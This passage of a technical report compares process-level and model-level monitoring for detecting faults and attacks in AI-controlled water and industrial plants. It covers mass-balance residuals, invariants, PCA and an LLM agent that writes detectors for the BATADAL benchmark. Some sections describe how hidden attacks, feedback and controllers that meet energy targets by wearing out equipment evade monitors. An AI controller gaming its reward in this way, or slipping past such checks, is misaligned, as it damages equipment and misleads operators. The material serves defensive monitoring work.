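The residual above is the difference between two successive gauge readings, and it contains the noise of both. If waves move the reading by 1 centimetre either way, the measured change can be wrong by 2. A state observer reduces this problem by keeping its own running estimate of the level. Each minute it makes a prediction from the flows and then corrects it by a fraction L of the discrepancy:

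prediction = last estimate + predicted change

new estimate = prediction + L × (reading − prediction)

The residual is now the reading minus the prediction. With L = 0.2, the frozen gauge gives residuals of −3.0, −5.4 and −7.3 centimetres in the first three minutes, and they level off at −15. The fault becomes easier to distinguish from noise over time.

The choice of L depends on which instruments are more reliable. At L = 1, the observer sets the estimate to the gauge reading every minute, and the residual stays at −3. At L = 0, it uses only the flow meters. A meter error of 1%, or 0.2 litres a second on the outflow, would then put the estimate off by 86 centimetres after a day.

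Observers are more valuable in plants where important quantities have no sensor. Urbina and colleagues write the general model, leaving out noise, as:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

y(t) = C x(t)

Here x is the state of the plant, u is the set of known inputs and y is the set of measurements. The matrices A and B describe how the state changes, and C describes which parts of it the sensors measure. In the tank, x is the level, A and C are 1, and B converts flows into a change of level. For a heat store like the ones in Darmstadt, x could contain the temperatures at a dozen heights, and C would pick out the three that have sensors. The observer would estimate the other temperatures from the heat entering and leaving, as accurately as the model allows.

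A simpler approach, an autoregressive model, predicts a sensor's next reading from its earlier ones. It is poor at detecting a frozen gauge, because after a run of readings at 3.00 metres it will usually predict another 3.00, and the residual will be close to zero. Urbina and colleagues found that state-space models of the form above limited the damage from hidden attacks better than autoregressive models did.

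The model's accuracy also affects how quickly an attacker can do damage undetected. A tank has a simple equation, but the acidity of water after a dose of acid is harder to predict, so the researchers fitted several models to recorded data. With the linear model, an attacker could push the pH below 5, where the acid damages the filters, in less than 3 minutes without being detected. With the best nonlinear model, this took more than 5 minutes.

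### Invariants

An invariant is a relation between measurements that holds whenever the plant works normally. Examples are the tank's mass balance and the rule that a pump produces flow when, and only when, it is running. Adepu and Mathur (2016), in *Using Process Invariants to Detect Cyber Attacks on a Water Treatment System*, derived one invariant from one part of a plant and programmed it into the controller there. Deriving invariants by hand for a whole plant takes an engineer a long time, so later work extracts them from operating records.

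*Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for two families of invariant. For pumps and valves, the program looks for flows that fall into clearly separate groups depending on whether a device is on or off. The residual is the measured flow minus the usual flow for that state, and the program skips the moments when the device is switching. For tanks, the program fits the change in level to all the metered flows and keeps the equation if it explains at least 60% of the variation.

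The program sets each invariant's tolerance from fault-free data. It finds the residual that only 1 reading in 1,000 exceeds and multiplies it by 1.5. If that residual were 1.6 centimetres a minute in the tank, the tolerance would be 2.4 centimetres a minute, and the frozen gauge would violate the invariant every minute.

A pump invariant detects the kind of fault seen in one recorded attack. The attackers switched off a pump, a standby pump started, and water kept flowing. Each reading was normal by itself, but the first pump was off while the downstream flow meter showed flow.

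Tolerances that must cover every operating condition tend to be too wide. *SAIN* points out that most invariants ignore the plant's state, and that attackers can work within the resulting loose limits. The tank's level might change by up to 9 centimetres a minute during a fast overnight fill but by no more than 2 during the day. A single limit of 9 would miss abnormal daytime changes of between 2 and 9 centimetres a minute. *SAIN* derives a separate, tighter limit for each state of the control program.

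### Principal component analysis

Engineers can also look for relations between measurements without a physical model. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the combinations of measurements that vary most in normal data. In a plant with 50 sensors, only a few combinations may account for most of the variation, because one change in demand moves many readings together.

A PCA monitor usually calculates two numbers. T² measures how far the plant has moved along the usual combinations, and Q measures how far the readings are from any mixture of those combinations. Suppose the inflow to the tank and the inlet pump's power use have a correlation of 0.9, so the usual combination is both rising or both falling. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, T² is about 2.4 and Q is 0, which is normal for a busy hour. If the power is 1.5 standard deviations above average and the flow is 1.5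 below, T² is 0 and Q is 4.5, against a normal average of 0.1. The pump is working hard and moving little water, so it may be worn or blocked.

PCA requires no knowledge of the plant, and it covers every sensor at once. But it can't distinguish a physical law from an operating habit. If operators have always run two pumps together, running one alone will raise Q even though nothing is wrong. PCA may also miss a law that involves only small variations, since it mainly captures the large ones.

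### A language model that writes the residuals

Unlike statistical methods, which need only data, physical residuals need an engineer's time. *PIA* (physics-informed agents; Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, November 2026) tested whether a language model could do the engineer's work. *INVARLLM* (2024) had already used a language model to help extract invariants, which it tested on records from two water testbeds.

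The test case was BATADAL, a public benchmark from a competition to detect attacks on a simulated city water network. It has 43 hourly signals: seven tank levels, the flow and on/off status of eleven pumps and a valve, and twelve pressures. One year of data has no attacks, a further six months contain seven, and a three-month test set contains seven more, each lasting between 24 and 110 hours. Most of the attackers hid their work by replaying old readings or shifting the true ones.

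The agent received a description of the network and data from the attack-free year, but no examples of attacks. For each residual, it chose a quantity to predict and the measurements to predict it from, and a standard regression estimated the constants. For a tank, the agent might propose that the change in level depends on the inflow and outflow, and the regression would estimate the tank's cross-sectional area.

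The agent had four tools. The first summarised each signal, and the second calculated correlations. The third fitted a proposed residual on part of the normal data, counted false alarms on another part, and artificially shifted each sensor's readings to see whether the residual responded. The fourth combined the residuals into a complete detector and listed any signals that none of them covered. The agent revised its set and submitted between 4 and 24 residuals. The language model had no role after that. The finished detector puts all residuals on a common scale and sounds an alarm if the largest exceeds a threshold set from normal data.

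The researchers compared this detector with six others that learn from data without physical equations. They measured performance mainly by F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of alarm hours that fell within an attack, and recall is the share of attack hours with an alarm. Then:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

PCA, for example, had a precision of 0.904 and a recall of 0.349 on the test set. Its alarms were usually right, but it raised none for about two-thirds of the time under attack. Its F1 was 0.504, the best of the six.

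| Detector | Precision (test) | Recall (test) | F1 (test) | F1 (first seven attacks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIA with Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.885 | 0.874 | 0.878 | 0.824 |
| PIA with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.862 | 0.640 | 0.731 | 0.769 |
| PCA | 0.904 | 0.349 | 0.504 | 0.628 |
| Autoencoder | 0.880 | 0.329 | 0.478 | 0.612 |
| Recurrent autoencoder | 0.766 | 0.329 | 0.460 | 0.555 |
| Recurrent forecaster | 0.885 | 0.191 | 0.311 | 0.539 |
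| Adversarially trained autoencoder | 0.682 | 0.171 | 0.273 | 0.147 |
| Isolation forest | 0.590 | 0.026 | 0.049 | 0.122 |

The improvement came almost entirely from recall. Most of the data-driven detectors caught the start of an attack but stopped flagging it once the attackers began to hide their work. In hidden attacks 8, 9, 12 and 13, none of these detectors kept the alarm on for more than 36% of the time, while PIA with Opus kept it on for between 82% and 99%. In attack 13, the attackers replayed old pressure readings from one pumping station. The replayed values were plausible by themselves, but they no longer agreed with the live pressure at the neighboring station.

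Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues attribute this to the size of the normal variation. Tank levels and flows vary widely with daily demand, so a false reading within that range registers as only a small deviation in a method that learns overall patterns. The difference between two neighbouring pressures barely varies in normal operation, so the same false reading is large by comparison.

The F1 figures exaggerate the difference somewhat, because they depend on each method's alarm threshold. Average precision, which summarises performance over all thresholds, was 0.899 on the test set for PIA with Opus and 0.713 for PCA. PIA with Sonnet scored 0.729, hardly better than PCA, so most of the F1 lead of PIA with Sonnet may come from a better-placed threshold.

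The researchers also removed parts of the agent's information to see which mattered. When agents had the description of the network but could not test their ideas on data, F1 fell by 0.28 for Opus and 0.22 for Sonnet, leaving both not far above PCA. Their relations were sensible but too loose for this particular network.

Other agents had the data and the tools, but only a one-sentence description and signals with meaningless names. They reached 0.858 with Opus and 0.842 with Sonnet. They worked out which signals were pumps by matching on/off signals with flows, then wrote the usual equations for them. Sonnet did better without the fuller description than with it, and the study gives no reason for this. The fuller description did improve diagnosis. Opus traced every attack it detected to the right equipment when it had that description, but only 71% when it didn't.

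The competition's results have been public since 2018, so the language models' training data may have included descriptions of the attacks. The run without names also helps with this problem, because those descriptions would be less useful to an agent that hasn't been told which network it is looking at.

A more serious gap in the comparison is that none of the six competing methods is a physical detector built by an engineer. The study therefore shows that physical residuals beat learned patterns on this benchmark, and that a language model can write good ones in about three minutes, but not whether the model's residuals are as good as an engineer's.

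The readings are also hourly, so a monitor would get only one new measurement in the 67 minutes before the tank overflows. The finished detector runs in milliseconds, so it could use more frequent readings, but nobody has tested it on them.

Every detector performed poorly on attack 14. The attackers altered the level reading from tank T4 on its way to a controller, while the level reported to the operators stayed in its normal range. PIA with Opus had an alarm on for 19% of the attack, and PCA and the autoencoder for 23%. All the alarms clustered around one brief disturbance. PIA with Opus detected "all seven" attacks in four of its five runs, so a short alarm was evidently enough to count as a detection.

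A false input of this kind makes the controller act wrongly without breaking any physical law. The pumps move real water and the flow meters measure it, so the recorded values can still agree with each other. Residuals for the control rules could expose the mismatch, because the pumps would switch at the wrong reported level. Four of the five Opus sessions included such rules, but they made little difference. The missing evidence was a record of the reading the controller received. An engineer would need the same record if an AI controller were acting on a false level.

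It matters that the language model only writes the detector and doesn't run it. According to Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security*, researchers who used a language model as the live detector on a water-treatment dataset got near-constant alerts and could not tell why it raised any particular one. PIA's finished detector is a list of about twenty equations, and an engineer can read all of them before it goes into service.

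### Missing instruments

That test used the SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) dataset, which comes from a small working treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The plant has six stages and 51 recorded sensors and actuators. The most widely used recording covers seven days of normal operation in December 2015 and four days with 36 attacks, at one reading a second.

Invariants have done less well there. According to Nijsse and colleagues, Geumhwan Cho's 2026 audit found that invariants extracted from the plant's data flagged only 13 to 16 of the 36 attacks. They attribute the misses to attacks that targeted stages without meters or stayed within the normal noise.

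Their own results are similar. Five invariants covered 12 of 35 attacks (counting two that ran together as one), meaning that more than 1% of the readings during each of those 12 attacks violated an invariant. Looser requirements for accepting an invariant gave a set of nine, which covered 20 attacks. The researchers loosened the requirements after noticing that the first set had missed the longest attack, so the figure of 20 probably overstates the method's performance a little.

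These invariants were designed to screen the data that several plants contribute to a shared detector, not to raise live alarms. The wider set flagged 0.36% of normal readings. That is harmless in a batch check, but at one reading every five seconds it amounts to about 62 flagged readings a day. A live monitor would need something like CUSUM to filter them.

Without the tank's outlet meter, an inflow of 30 litres a second and a steady level reading of 3.0 metres could mean either that the gauge has frozen or that customers are using 30 litres a second. No calculation can separate the two, because the balance has one unknown too many.

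The same thing happened on WADI, a water distribution testbed at the same university. WADI doesn't meter all consumer demand, so the program found no reliable tank balance. That left seven pump and valve rules, which covered 3 of 14 attacks. On HAI, a testbed with a boiler and a steam turbine, the program found no pump or valve rules and only three weak balances. The HAI result applies only to water balances and simple on/off rules. Energy balances might work better on a boiler, but this study didn't try them.

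These failures are less dangerous because they are predictable. An engineer can list everything an AI controller can change and check that each item appears in at least one relation with a measurement the plant actually takes. PIA's fourth tool does a similar check for signals. If no relation covers a valve, the plant usually needs another meter, which better software can't replace.

The results for BATADAL and SWaT don't contradict each other, because one study counts hours and the other counts attacks, and nobody has yet run PIA on SWaT. The BATADAL network is also a simulation in which every pump has a flow reading, so it has more relations to check than most real plants.

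Data-driven detectors have caught more of the SWaT attacks than the invariants did. *A Causality-Inspired Approach for Anomaly Detection in a Water Treatment Testbed* reports that its method detected 32 of 36 attacks, compared with 31 for a group of neural networks and 24 for an older method. The papers probably count detections differently, and the totals leave out false alarms. The results are still a reason to run a statistical monitor beside the physical one, particularly in parts of a plant with few meters.

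### The limits of public datasets

Most of this evidence comes from a handful of recordings, and SWaT has peculiarities that affect almost every score. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) notes that one attack lasted 598 minutes and all the others less than 30. That attack makes up about two-thirds of the attack time. In the study by Nijsse and colleagues, the attacks caught by the wider set of invariants account for 82% of the attack readings, compared with 10% for the narrower set, mainly because the wider set caught the long attack. An F1 score calculated reading by reading also depends heavily on whether the detector catches that attack.

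The labels have errors too. The 2021 evaluation found one attack whose start and end times matched nothing in the official list, and discrepancies in the stated causes of others. Some chemical sensors also drifted between the normal days and the attack days, by up to 18 times their normal spread. Removing those sensors and fixing a scaling fault raised the F1 of Nijsse and colleagues' neural-network detector from 0.27 to 0.756. Because data preparation can change scores this much, it is hard to compare detectors across papers.

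SWaT's attackers also made little effort to hide. In *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2019) describe an attack similar to the frozen gauge, in which the first tank's level reading stays at 700 millimetres for 20 minutes while a pump empties the tank. They note that attackers who changed an actuator usually left the effects visible in the data. Equipment faults aren't deliberately hidden, so this matters less for detecting a worn valve than for detecting a skilled intruder.

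In *Between Zeros and Ones*, Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026) cut the SWaT, WADI and HAI recordings into windows of 60 readings and scored each window for drift, sudden spikes, oscillation, repetition and switching. HAI's attacks had strong spikes and drift, while WADI's were mostly repetitive. In SWaT, the typical attack window had smaller jumps than normal operation (a spike score of 0.032 against 0.216) because many attacks froze the readings. However, one long attack supplies most of the attack windows, so the SWaT figures may describe it more than the other 35.

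A detector that does well on one of these datasets may therefore have learned to find only one kind of fault. Kampourakis and colleagues also trained a standard classifier on their scores. It separated attacks from normal operation with an average F1 of 85% on SWaT, but this fell to 38% when it also had to name the dominant behaviour. They caution that the second task is harder and that the labels come from their own scoring method, so the fall doesn't prove that ordinary tests hide failures. But it suggests that an operator would learn little about what to do from such a detector's alarm. A window of 60 readings is also too short for faults that develop over hours.

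SUTD's *Summary of available datasets* lists SWaT releases up to March 2026, but Nijsse and colleagues still used the December 2015 release, as most comparisons do.

SWaT and BATADAL record plants under fixed control rules, and their abnormal periods are attacks by people, so neither dataset includes poor decisions by a learned model. An AI controller would also change what counts as normal. The agent's unfamiliar valve movements at Yokkaichi might well have set off a PCA monitor fitted to manual operation, and an invariant that describes when an old controller switched its pumps might set off an alarm under a new one. The tank's mass balance would still hold, because it doesn't depend on who or what chose the inflow. An engineer who installs an AI controller can therefore keep the physical balances, but has to refit the statistical models and replace the rules that describe the old control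 logic.

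## Why each kind of monitoring misses faults that the other can show

Detectors miss some faults because of poor thresholds or weak models, which engineers can improve. But no detector can find a fault if its data would be the same without the fault. Model-level and process-level monitoring both miss faults for this second reason, though mostly different ones.

### The argument for measuring the process

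The case for sensing the plant itself has three premises:

1. The harm to prevent is a state of the plant, such as an overflowing tank, a ruptured pipe or a burnt-out pump.
2. A model-level monitor uses only what the model receives, computes and emits.
3. Two different states of the plant, one safe and one dangerous, can produce identical data at the model.

If all three are true, no monitor built on the model's data alone can tell the safe state from the dangerous one.

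The premise about harm limits the argument to physical damage. It leaves out wasted money, which shows up on the electricity bill. The premise about the monitor's data is true by definition, but the data it covers varies by site because some models receive far more of the plant's readings than others.

The premise about identical data needs an example. Suppose a technician recalibrates the tank's level gauge wrongly, so that it reads 1.6 metres too low. A pump draws water out at the same rate whatever the depth, and the level is steady. Compare this tank with a healthy one:

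| | Healthy tank | Tank with the faulty gauge |
|---|---|---|
| Level reading | 3.0 m | 3.0 m |
| Metered outflow | 20 litres a second | 20 litres a second |
| AI controller's setpoint for inflow | 20 litres a second | 20 litres a second |
| Actual level | 3.0 m | 4.6 m |
| Float switch at 4.5 m | Dry | Wet |

The AI controller receives the same inputs in both cases, does the same calculation and issues the same setpoint. Its out-of-distribution score, its uncertainty and its log are therefore the same too. If it now starts an overnight fill at 3 centimetres a minute, the second tank overflows after 13 minutes, when the gauge reads 3.4 metres. A more powerful detector would not help, because identical inputs give it nothing to work with. (A detector with some randomness in it might give different answers for the two tanks, but only by luck.)

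The float switch does distinguish them. It measures the plant, and the AI controller doesn't use its reading. The mass balance is also process-level monitoring, but it doesn't distinguish them because the gauge is wrong by a constant amount. The gauge still measures every change in level correctly, so the residual stays at zero.

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the general rule for plants that linear equations can describe. A disturbance u is undetectable if

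y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at every time t

Here y is the data that the monitor receives, and x₁ and x₂ are two starting states of the plant. The left side describes a plant with the disturbance, and the right side describes one without it. For the faulty gauge, x₁ is 4.6 metres, u is the error of −1.6 metres and x₂ is 3.0 metres. Leaks, changes in demand and failures of pumps or sensors all fit the same form.

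The rule covers every deterministic monitor, whether it watches the process or the model. Adding an instrument helps because it adds a measurement to y, and the two plants may differ on that measurement. Following the data over time also helps. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that a monitor that looks at one moment at a time can't detect any disturbance that acts on the plant itself, while one that follows the dynamics can detect many of them. Injecting a test signal doesn't help in the worst cases. If an engineer varies the inflow to the tank with the faulty gauge, the reading and the water level rise and fall together, exactly as they would in a tank with a working gauge.

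The argument proves only that such pairs of states exist, not that they are common or that model-level monitoring is useless for detecting the many faults that do change the model's data.

### The valve light at Three Mile Island

A command can be correct while the equipment does something else. On 28 March 1979, pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, instruments in the control room indicated that the valve was closed, so the staff did not know that cooling water was escaping.

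The President's Commission that investigated the accident found that the light on the control panel showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed. The plant had installed the light because the same valve had stuck open a year earlier.

The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. The reactor lost more than a third of its cooling water, and the uncovered fuel was severely damaged. Even a complete log of commands would have misled the operators as the light did, because it would have contained a correct order to close the valve.

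Other instruments did respond to the leak. The drain pipe below the valve reached 285 °F (141 °C), and one of the plant's procedures treated 200 °F (93 °C) as a sign of an open valve. The operators discounted the reading because a small leak had already kept that pipe hot for some time. Meanwhile, steam forming in the reactor was pushing water into the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the system's pressure. The operators mistook the rising water level there for a sign that the reactor had plenty of water. The warning sign was a rising level together with a falling pressure, and neither gauge showed both.

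Three Mile Island is therefore strong evidence for measuring the valve's position directly, but weaker evidence that more process data would have been enough. US reactor licensing rules now include an item on "Direct Indication of Relief and Safety Valve Position", listed in the NRC's *References and Guidance*.

### Objections

Some AI controllers already receive a lot of process data. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a controller for chillers, the machines that cool water for air conditioning, at a university and a large mixed-use building. Every five minutes, the controller received 50 measurements, including temperatures, flows and equipment status. A program with access to those inputs could calculate an energy balance, and so monitor the process using the model's own data.

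This is a fair objection to any claim that the two kinds of monitoring must always have separate data. But the designers chose those 50 measurements from a longer list because they were relevant to control, and a reading that helps to save energy may not reveal a fault. At Darmstadt, the engineers deliberately withheld the gas and heat meter readings from the AI controller.

A controller can also receive a reading without checking it. Luo and colleagues rewarded their chiller controller only for using less energy. To keep the plant within 24 limits on its measurements, the controller discarded any action that a learned model predicted would break one. The researchers acknowledge that the limits hold only if that model is correct. Discarding actions does not test whether the readings agree with each other, so a bad sensor could make both the model's predictions and the limit checks wrong.

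Prediction error reveals a frozen gauge about as well as the mass balance does, provided the model receives both flows. However, it compares the model's predictions only with instrument readings. In the tank whose gauge reads too low, the model can predict every reading to the millimetre and still be wrong about the water level by 1.6 metres.

A learned model may also predict well without having learned what its actions do. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes learned control of heating and cooling valves in real buildings. The designers predicted the effect of an action by looking up similar moments in past data. For some units, open valves went with hot rooms, because the old controller had opened the valves in response to the heat. Read as cause and effect, this pattern would mean that opening a cooling valve warms a room. The designers added physical corrections for each unit. Without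 them, such a model could have had small errors while the old controller was in charge and large ones once a new controller acted differently.

Retraining can also hide slow faults. Luo and colleagues retrained their model every day on all the data collected so far, which is sensible for control because equipment changes. But if a heat exchanger fouls slowly over a year, daily retraining will gradually build its poor performance into the model's predictions, and the prediction error may never become large. Prediction error is good evidence of sudden changes in quantities that the plant measures correctly, but it is poor evidence of slow changes and no evidence about quantities that the model does not predict.

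Plant operators raise a more practical objection: they already have alarms. An alarm on a tank's level is process-level monitoring, so they already have most of what the argument calls for. But it is unclear whether existing alarms cover the ways an AI controller can go wrong. They might for a single tank. If overflow is the only danger and a separate float switch shuts the inlet at 4.5 metres, further monitoring gives operators more time for repairs but adds little safety.

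It is harder to say the same of a gas plant or a refinery. Engineers set the alarm limits for the way people used to run the equipment, and an AI controller may run it differently, as the unfamiliar valve movements at Yokkaichi showed. An alarm based on the level reading has the same 1.6-metre error as the gauge, so it does not sound even when the liquid reaches the brim. Many plants also have no alarm for slow damage, such as that caused by a compressor starting too often. Even when an alarm sounds, somebody has to notice it. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued by the US cybersecurity agency and eight partner agencies, warns that people who rely too heavily on an AI can miss safety information that the AI misses, and can lose the skill to run equipment by hand.

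### The argument for watching the model

A similar argument runs in the other direction:

1. Monitoring should give warning of a bad action before it does damage.
2. A process-level monitor uses only what the plant has done so far.
3. Two controllers that will act differently tomorrow can have acted identically until today.

A monitor that uses only plant data therefore cannot tell those two controllers apart until they behave differently, and by then one of them has acted badly.

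Suppose a server restarts and loads last year's version of the tank's AI controller. Both versions give the same setpoints at levels between 2 and 4 metres, but above 4 metres the old one keeps filling. If the level stays below 4 metres for three weeks, the plant's records for those weeks will be the same as they would have been under the approved version. A comparison of digital fingerprints finds the mismatch before the old version issues its first setpoint. (The check takes some upkeep. With a model that changes every day, like the one for the chillers, somebody or something has to approve a new fingerprint every day.)

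A defect inside the approved version of the model is harder to find. Until something triggers it, live signals from both the model and the plant look normal, so watching the model live is no better than watching the plant for finding this kind of fault. But engineers can copy the model, give the copy a level of 4.9 metres and read its setpoint without moving any water. Nobody would test the real tank that way.

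Checking the AI controller's output can also catch bad actions before they affect anything physical. If the controller calls for 50 litres a second while customers use 20, the level will rise 9 centimetres a minute. A program that compares the setpoint with current demand could hold the setpoint back in a fraction of a second. The high-level alarm at 4.5 metres would not sound for 17 minutes, and the mass balance check would never detect the problem.

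A plant may look normal because something else is correcting the AI. In the chiller installations, the building management system checked every action for safety and could change it before passing it to the equipment. If the model issued an unsafe action every hour, the temperatures might not show it. To see the fault, an engineer would need to compare the record of actions the model sent with the record of those the equipment received.

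### Faults that feedback hides

A controller is designed to cancel disturbances, which include many faults. *Formally expressing the semantics of observer-based fault detection software* (2013) makes the general point that feedback weakens a fault's effect, which makes the fault harder to detect.

The tank is steady at 3.0 metres, with inflow and outflow both at 0.020 cubic metres a second, when a crack opens below the waterline and leaks 0.003 cubic metres a second. The level dips slightly, the AI controller raises the inflow to 0.023, and the level returns to 3.0 metres and stays there.

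By the measure that operators watch most, the tank is now perfect. But the flow meters show more water entering than leaving, so the balance predicts a rise:

(0.023 − 0.020) × 60 / 20 = 0.009 metres = 0.9 centimetres a minute

The measured change is zero, which makes the residual −0.9. The CUSUM test that caught the frozen gauge has an allowance of 1 centimetre a minute, which is just too large:

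S = max(0, 0 + 0.9 − 1) = 0

The sum stays at zero. Ripples and meter noise might eventually push it over the threshold, but nobody could predict when. Meanwhile, the tank loses 259 cubic metres a day, more than four times what it holds.

A better-tuned test would catch this leak. The original version ignores the sign of each residual, so it needs a large allowance to absorb the ripples. A leak always pushes the residual the same way, while ripples push it both ways and mostly cancel out. Engineers can therefore keep the sign and use a smaller allowance, such as half the size of the leak they want to find:

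g = max(0, g − r − 0.45)

With r at −0.9, this sum grows by 0.45 centimetres a minute and passes the threshold of 5 in the twelfth minute.

Meter accuracy limits this improvement. If each meter is accurate to 1%, their combined error is at most 0.43 litres a second, well below the leak of 3. If each is accurate only to 10%, the combined error could reach 4.3 litres a second, and no choice of allowance would distinguish the leak from meter error. The balance cannot detect a leak beyond the outlet meter, because the meter counts the lost water as demand. The meter then reads 23 litres a second, and the residual is zero.

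The leak also shows in the AI controller's log, where the inflow command has risen by 15%. Whether anyone would notice depends on how much customer demand varies. If demand moves between 12 and 30 litres a second during the day, a command of 23 is ordinary. At night, with demand steady at 8, the same leak raises the command to 11, a 38% increase that stands out in a comparison with other nights. Engineers could also compare the command with the metered outflow at any hour, but this is the mass balance again with the command in place of the inlet meter, and it works only if the valve delivers the commanded flow.

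The correction also uses up spare capacity. The inlet can deliver at most 50 litres a second. When demand peaks at 48, the tank needs 51 to stay level, so it begins to drain.

An aircraft's autopilot can also hide a developing problem. On 19 February 1985, an engine lost thrust on a China Airlines Boeing 747 flying from Taipei to Los Angeles. The autopilot stayed on while the crew worked on the engine, and then the aircraft went out of control. The crew regained control, but two of the 274 people on board suffered serious injuries. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, named the captain's over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing cause. This Day in Aviation's *19 February 1985* reprints the NTSB's finding that the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control".

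In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) cut away parts of the propeller blades on a small quadrotor drone and flew it 247 times with 0%, 10% or 15% damage. At 10% damage, the drone followed its path almost as well as an intact one. It sometimes went out of control at 15%, and consistently did near 30%.

The researchers looked for a warning in the speeds of the rotors, which the flight controller adjusts to keep the drone on course. A system close to instability recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so successive readings are more alike. They were more alike at 15% damage than in intact flight in 76% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. At 10% damage the figure was 59%, which is too weak for an alarm based on one reading. The method needs a record of healthy behaviour for comparison, and it does not identify the fault or measure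 how close the system is to instability. But van Beers and colleagues consider the signals between a controller and the system it controls the best place to look for a warning, and the 15% recorded in the tank's log is one such signal.

Chemical plants have many control loops, so a correction in one place can spread to others. Researchers often study this on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated plant modelled on a real one. *Distributed dynamic modeling and monitoring for large-scale industrial processes under closed-loop control* (2018) describes a case in which the temperature of the incoming cooling water changes suddenly. The cooling water flow increases, and after about 10 hours the temperature in the separator, a vessel downstream, is back to normal. An engineer who checked only the separator temperature the next day would see no sign of the change.

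Watching the controller's effort isn't always enough either. In *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control*, Lippi, Johard and Landucci (2026) cut off one of the raw materials in the same simulated plant. They varied a setpoint slightly for 10 hours and recorded how the reactor's pressure, its cooling valve and the product's composition responded. The pressure and valve responses both stayed within the range that covers 95% of normal runs, even though the fault was severe. A statistical test that combined all three responses clearly separated the faulty runs from the normal ones.

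The combined test compares whole batches of 10-hour experiments, so it is not a live alarm. The study also had only 10 runs for each condition. The Q statistic from principal component analysis, a simpler method, also responded to the lost feed. The result is still a useful warning against monitoring commands one at a time.

Lippi and colleagues also changed the cooling water temperature. The controller compensated by opening the cooling valve further, and the combined test showed no difference from normal operation. They count this as avoiding a false alarm, which is reasonable if the aim is to find faults that alter how the plant responds. An operator might still want to know that the valve is further open, because this leaves less capacity for extra cooling.

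### Eight faults compared

The table applies both arguments to the tank and its equipment. The times assume one plant reading a minute and an AI controller that acts every three minutes.

| Fault | Model-level monitoring | Process-level monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Level gauge freezes while the tank fills | Prediction error after 3 minutes, if the model receives both flows | Balance alarm in the third minute |
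| Inlet valve sticks | Level doesn't respond as predicted, after 3 to 6 minutes | Measured inflow differs from the setpoint within a minute |
| Inlet pump fouls | Little or nothing while the pump still delivers the requested flow | More power for the same flow, over weeks, if the pump has a power meter |
| Outlet closed for maintenance (harmless) | Unusual-input alarm within 3 minutes | Nothing, because the flows and the level agree |
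| Wrong model version | Fingerprint mismatch before the first command | Nothing until the two versions act differently |
| Leak of 3 litres a second, offset by the AI controller | Command 15% higher within minutes, unless demand hides it | Alarm in the twelfth minute with the signed test, none to rely on with the original one |
| Energy target met by wearing out equipment | Excellent scores, but a count of start commands shows the problem within hours | Starts per hour at once, signs of damage after months |
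| Unauthorised setpoint within the permitted range | No matching output in the AI's log, as soon as someone compares it with the setpoint in force | Nothing, unless the level approaches a limit |

A check that finds nothing wrong can still be useful. If a crew closes the outlet and the mass balance shows no discrepancy, the operator can tell that the water is where it should be.

In the row on worn equipment, unlike the others, the model has no fault in the ordinary sense, because it does what its designers rewarded. For example, manufacturers limit how often a fixed-speed air compressor may start in an hour. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) describes a compressed-air controller whose designers added a penalty for exceeding this limit. Without this penalty, a controller that saved energy by constantly switching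 the compressor on and off would score well until the compressor failed.

*Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* (2026) puts the cost of each compressor start in a heat pump at €0.0133, based on a replacement cost of about €2,000 and a rated life of about 150,000 starts. Running day and night, the compressor would reach that number in a little over four years at 4 starts an hour, or in about ten months at 20. No single start would look wrong in the log or in the plant's data, so somebody has to count the starts and compare the total with the rated life.

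Designers do not always include wear in the reward. *Degradation-Aware Pumping Control of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two controllers for a plant that stores energy by pumping water uphill, and only one of them received any signal about degradation during training. A badly chosen reward can also cause problems sooner than wear does. The designers in *From Data to Valves* gave no bonus for using less energy than the target, because a controller could have earned it by keeping a valve closed while the room became uncomfortable. With such a bonus, the reward would have looked normal, but a thermometer in the room would have shown the problem the same day.

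Process data are least useful for detecting the unauthorised setpoint, although they may still expose an intruder who makes the plant behave unusually. In two of the attacks on the simulated BATADAL water network, the attackers switched on a reserve pump and did not hide it. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues found that nearly every detector flagged both attacks from start to finish, since reserve pumps normally stand idle. A setpoint of 24 litres a second, in a tank that often runs at 24, would not stand out in this way.

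Even when the plant reacts, its measurements may not show who or what is responsible. *On the Feasibility of Distinguishing Between Process Disturbances and Intrusions* (2017) compared an ordinary disturbance with a deliberate manipulation in the Tennessee Eastman simulation. The plant reacted almost identically to both, and in each case it shut down after 17 hours and 43 minutes because the liquid in one vessel had fallen too low. The process data showed that something was wrong, but an investigator would have needed a record of the commands to find out whether somebody had caused it.

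## When the plant's own measurements cannot be trusted

Process-level monitoring works only if some of the plant's instruments are accurate. The tank's miscalibrated gauge read 3.0 metres when the water was at 4.6. The float switch exposed the error because it worked independently of the gauge.

### What makes a measurement independent

An independent measurement has its own sensor, wiring, network and software, separate from those that supply the AI controller's data. It should also have its own power supply and, if possible, work on a different physical principle. Each shared part allows a common-cause failure, in which one event disables or corrupts several devices at once.

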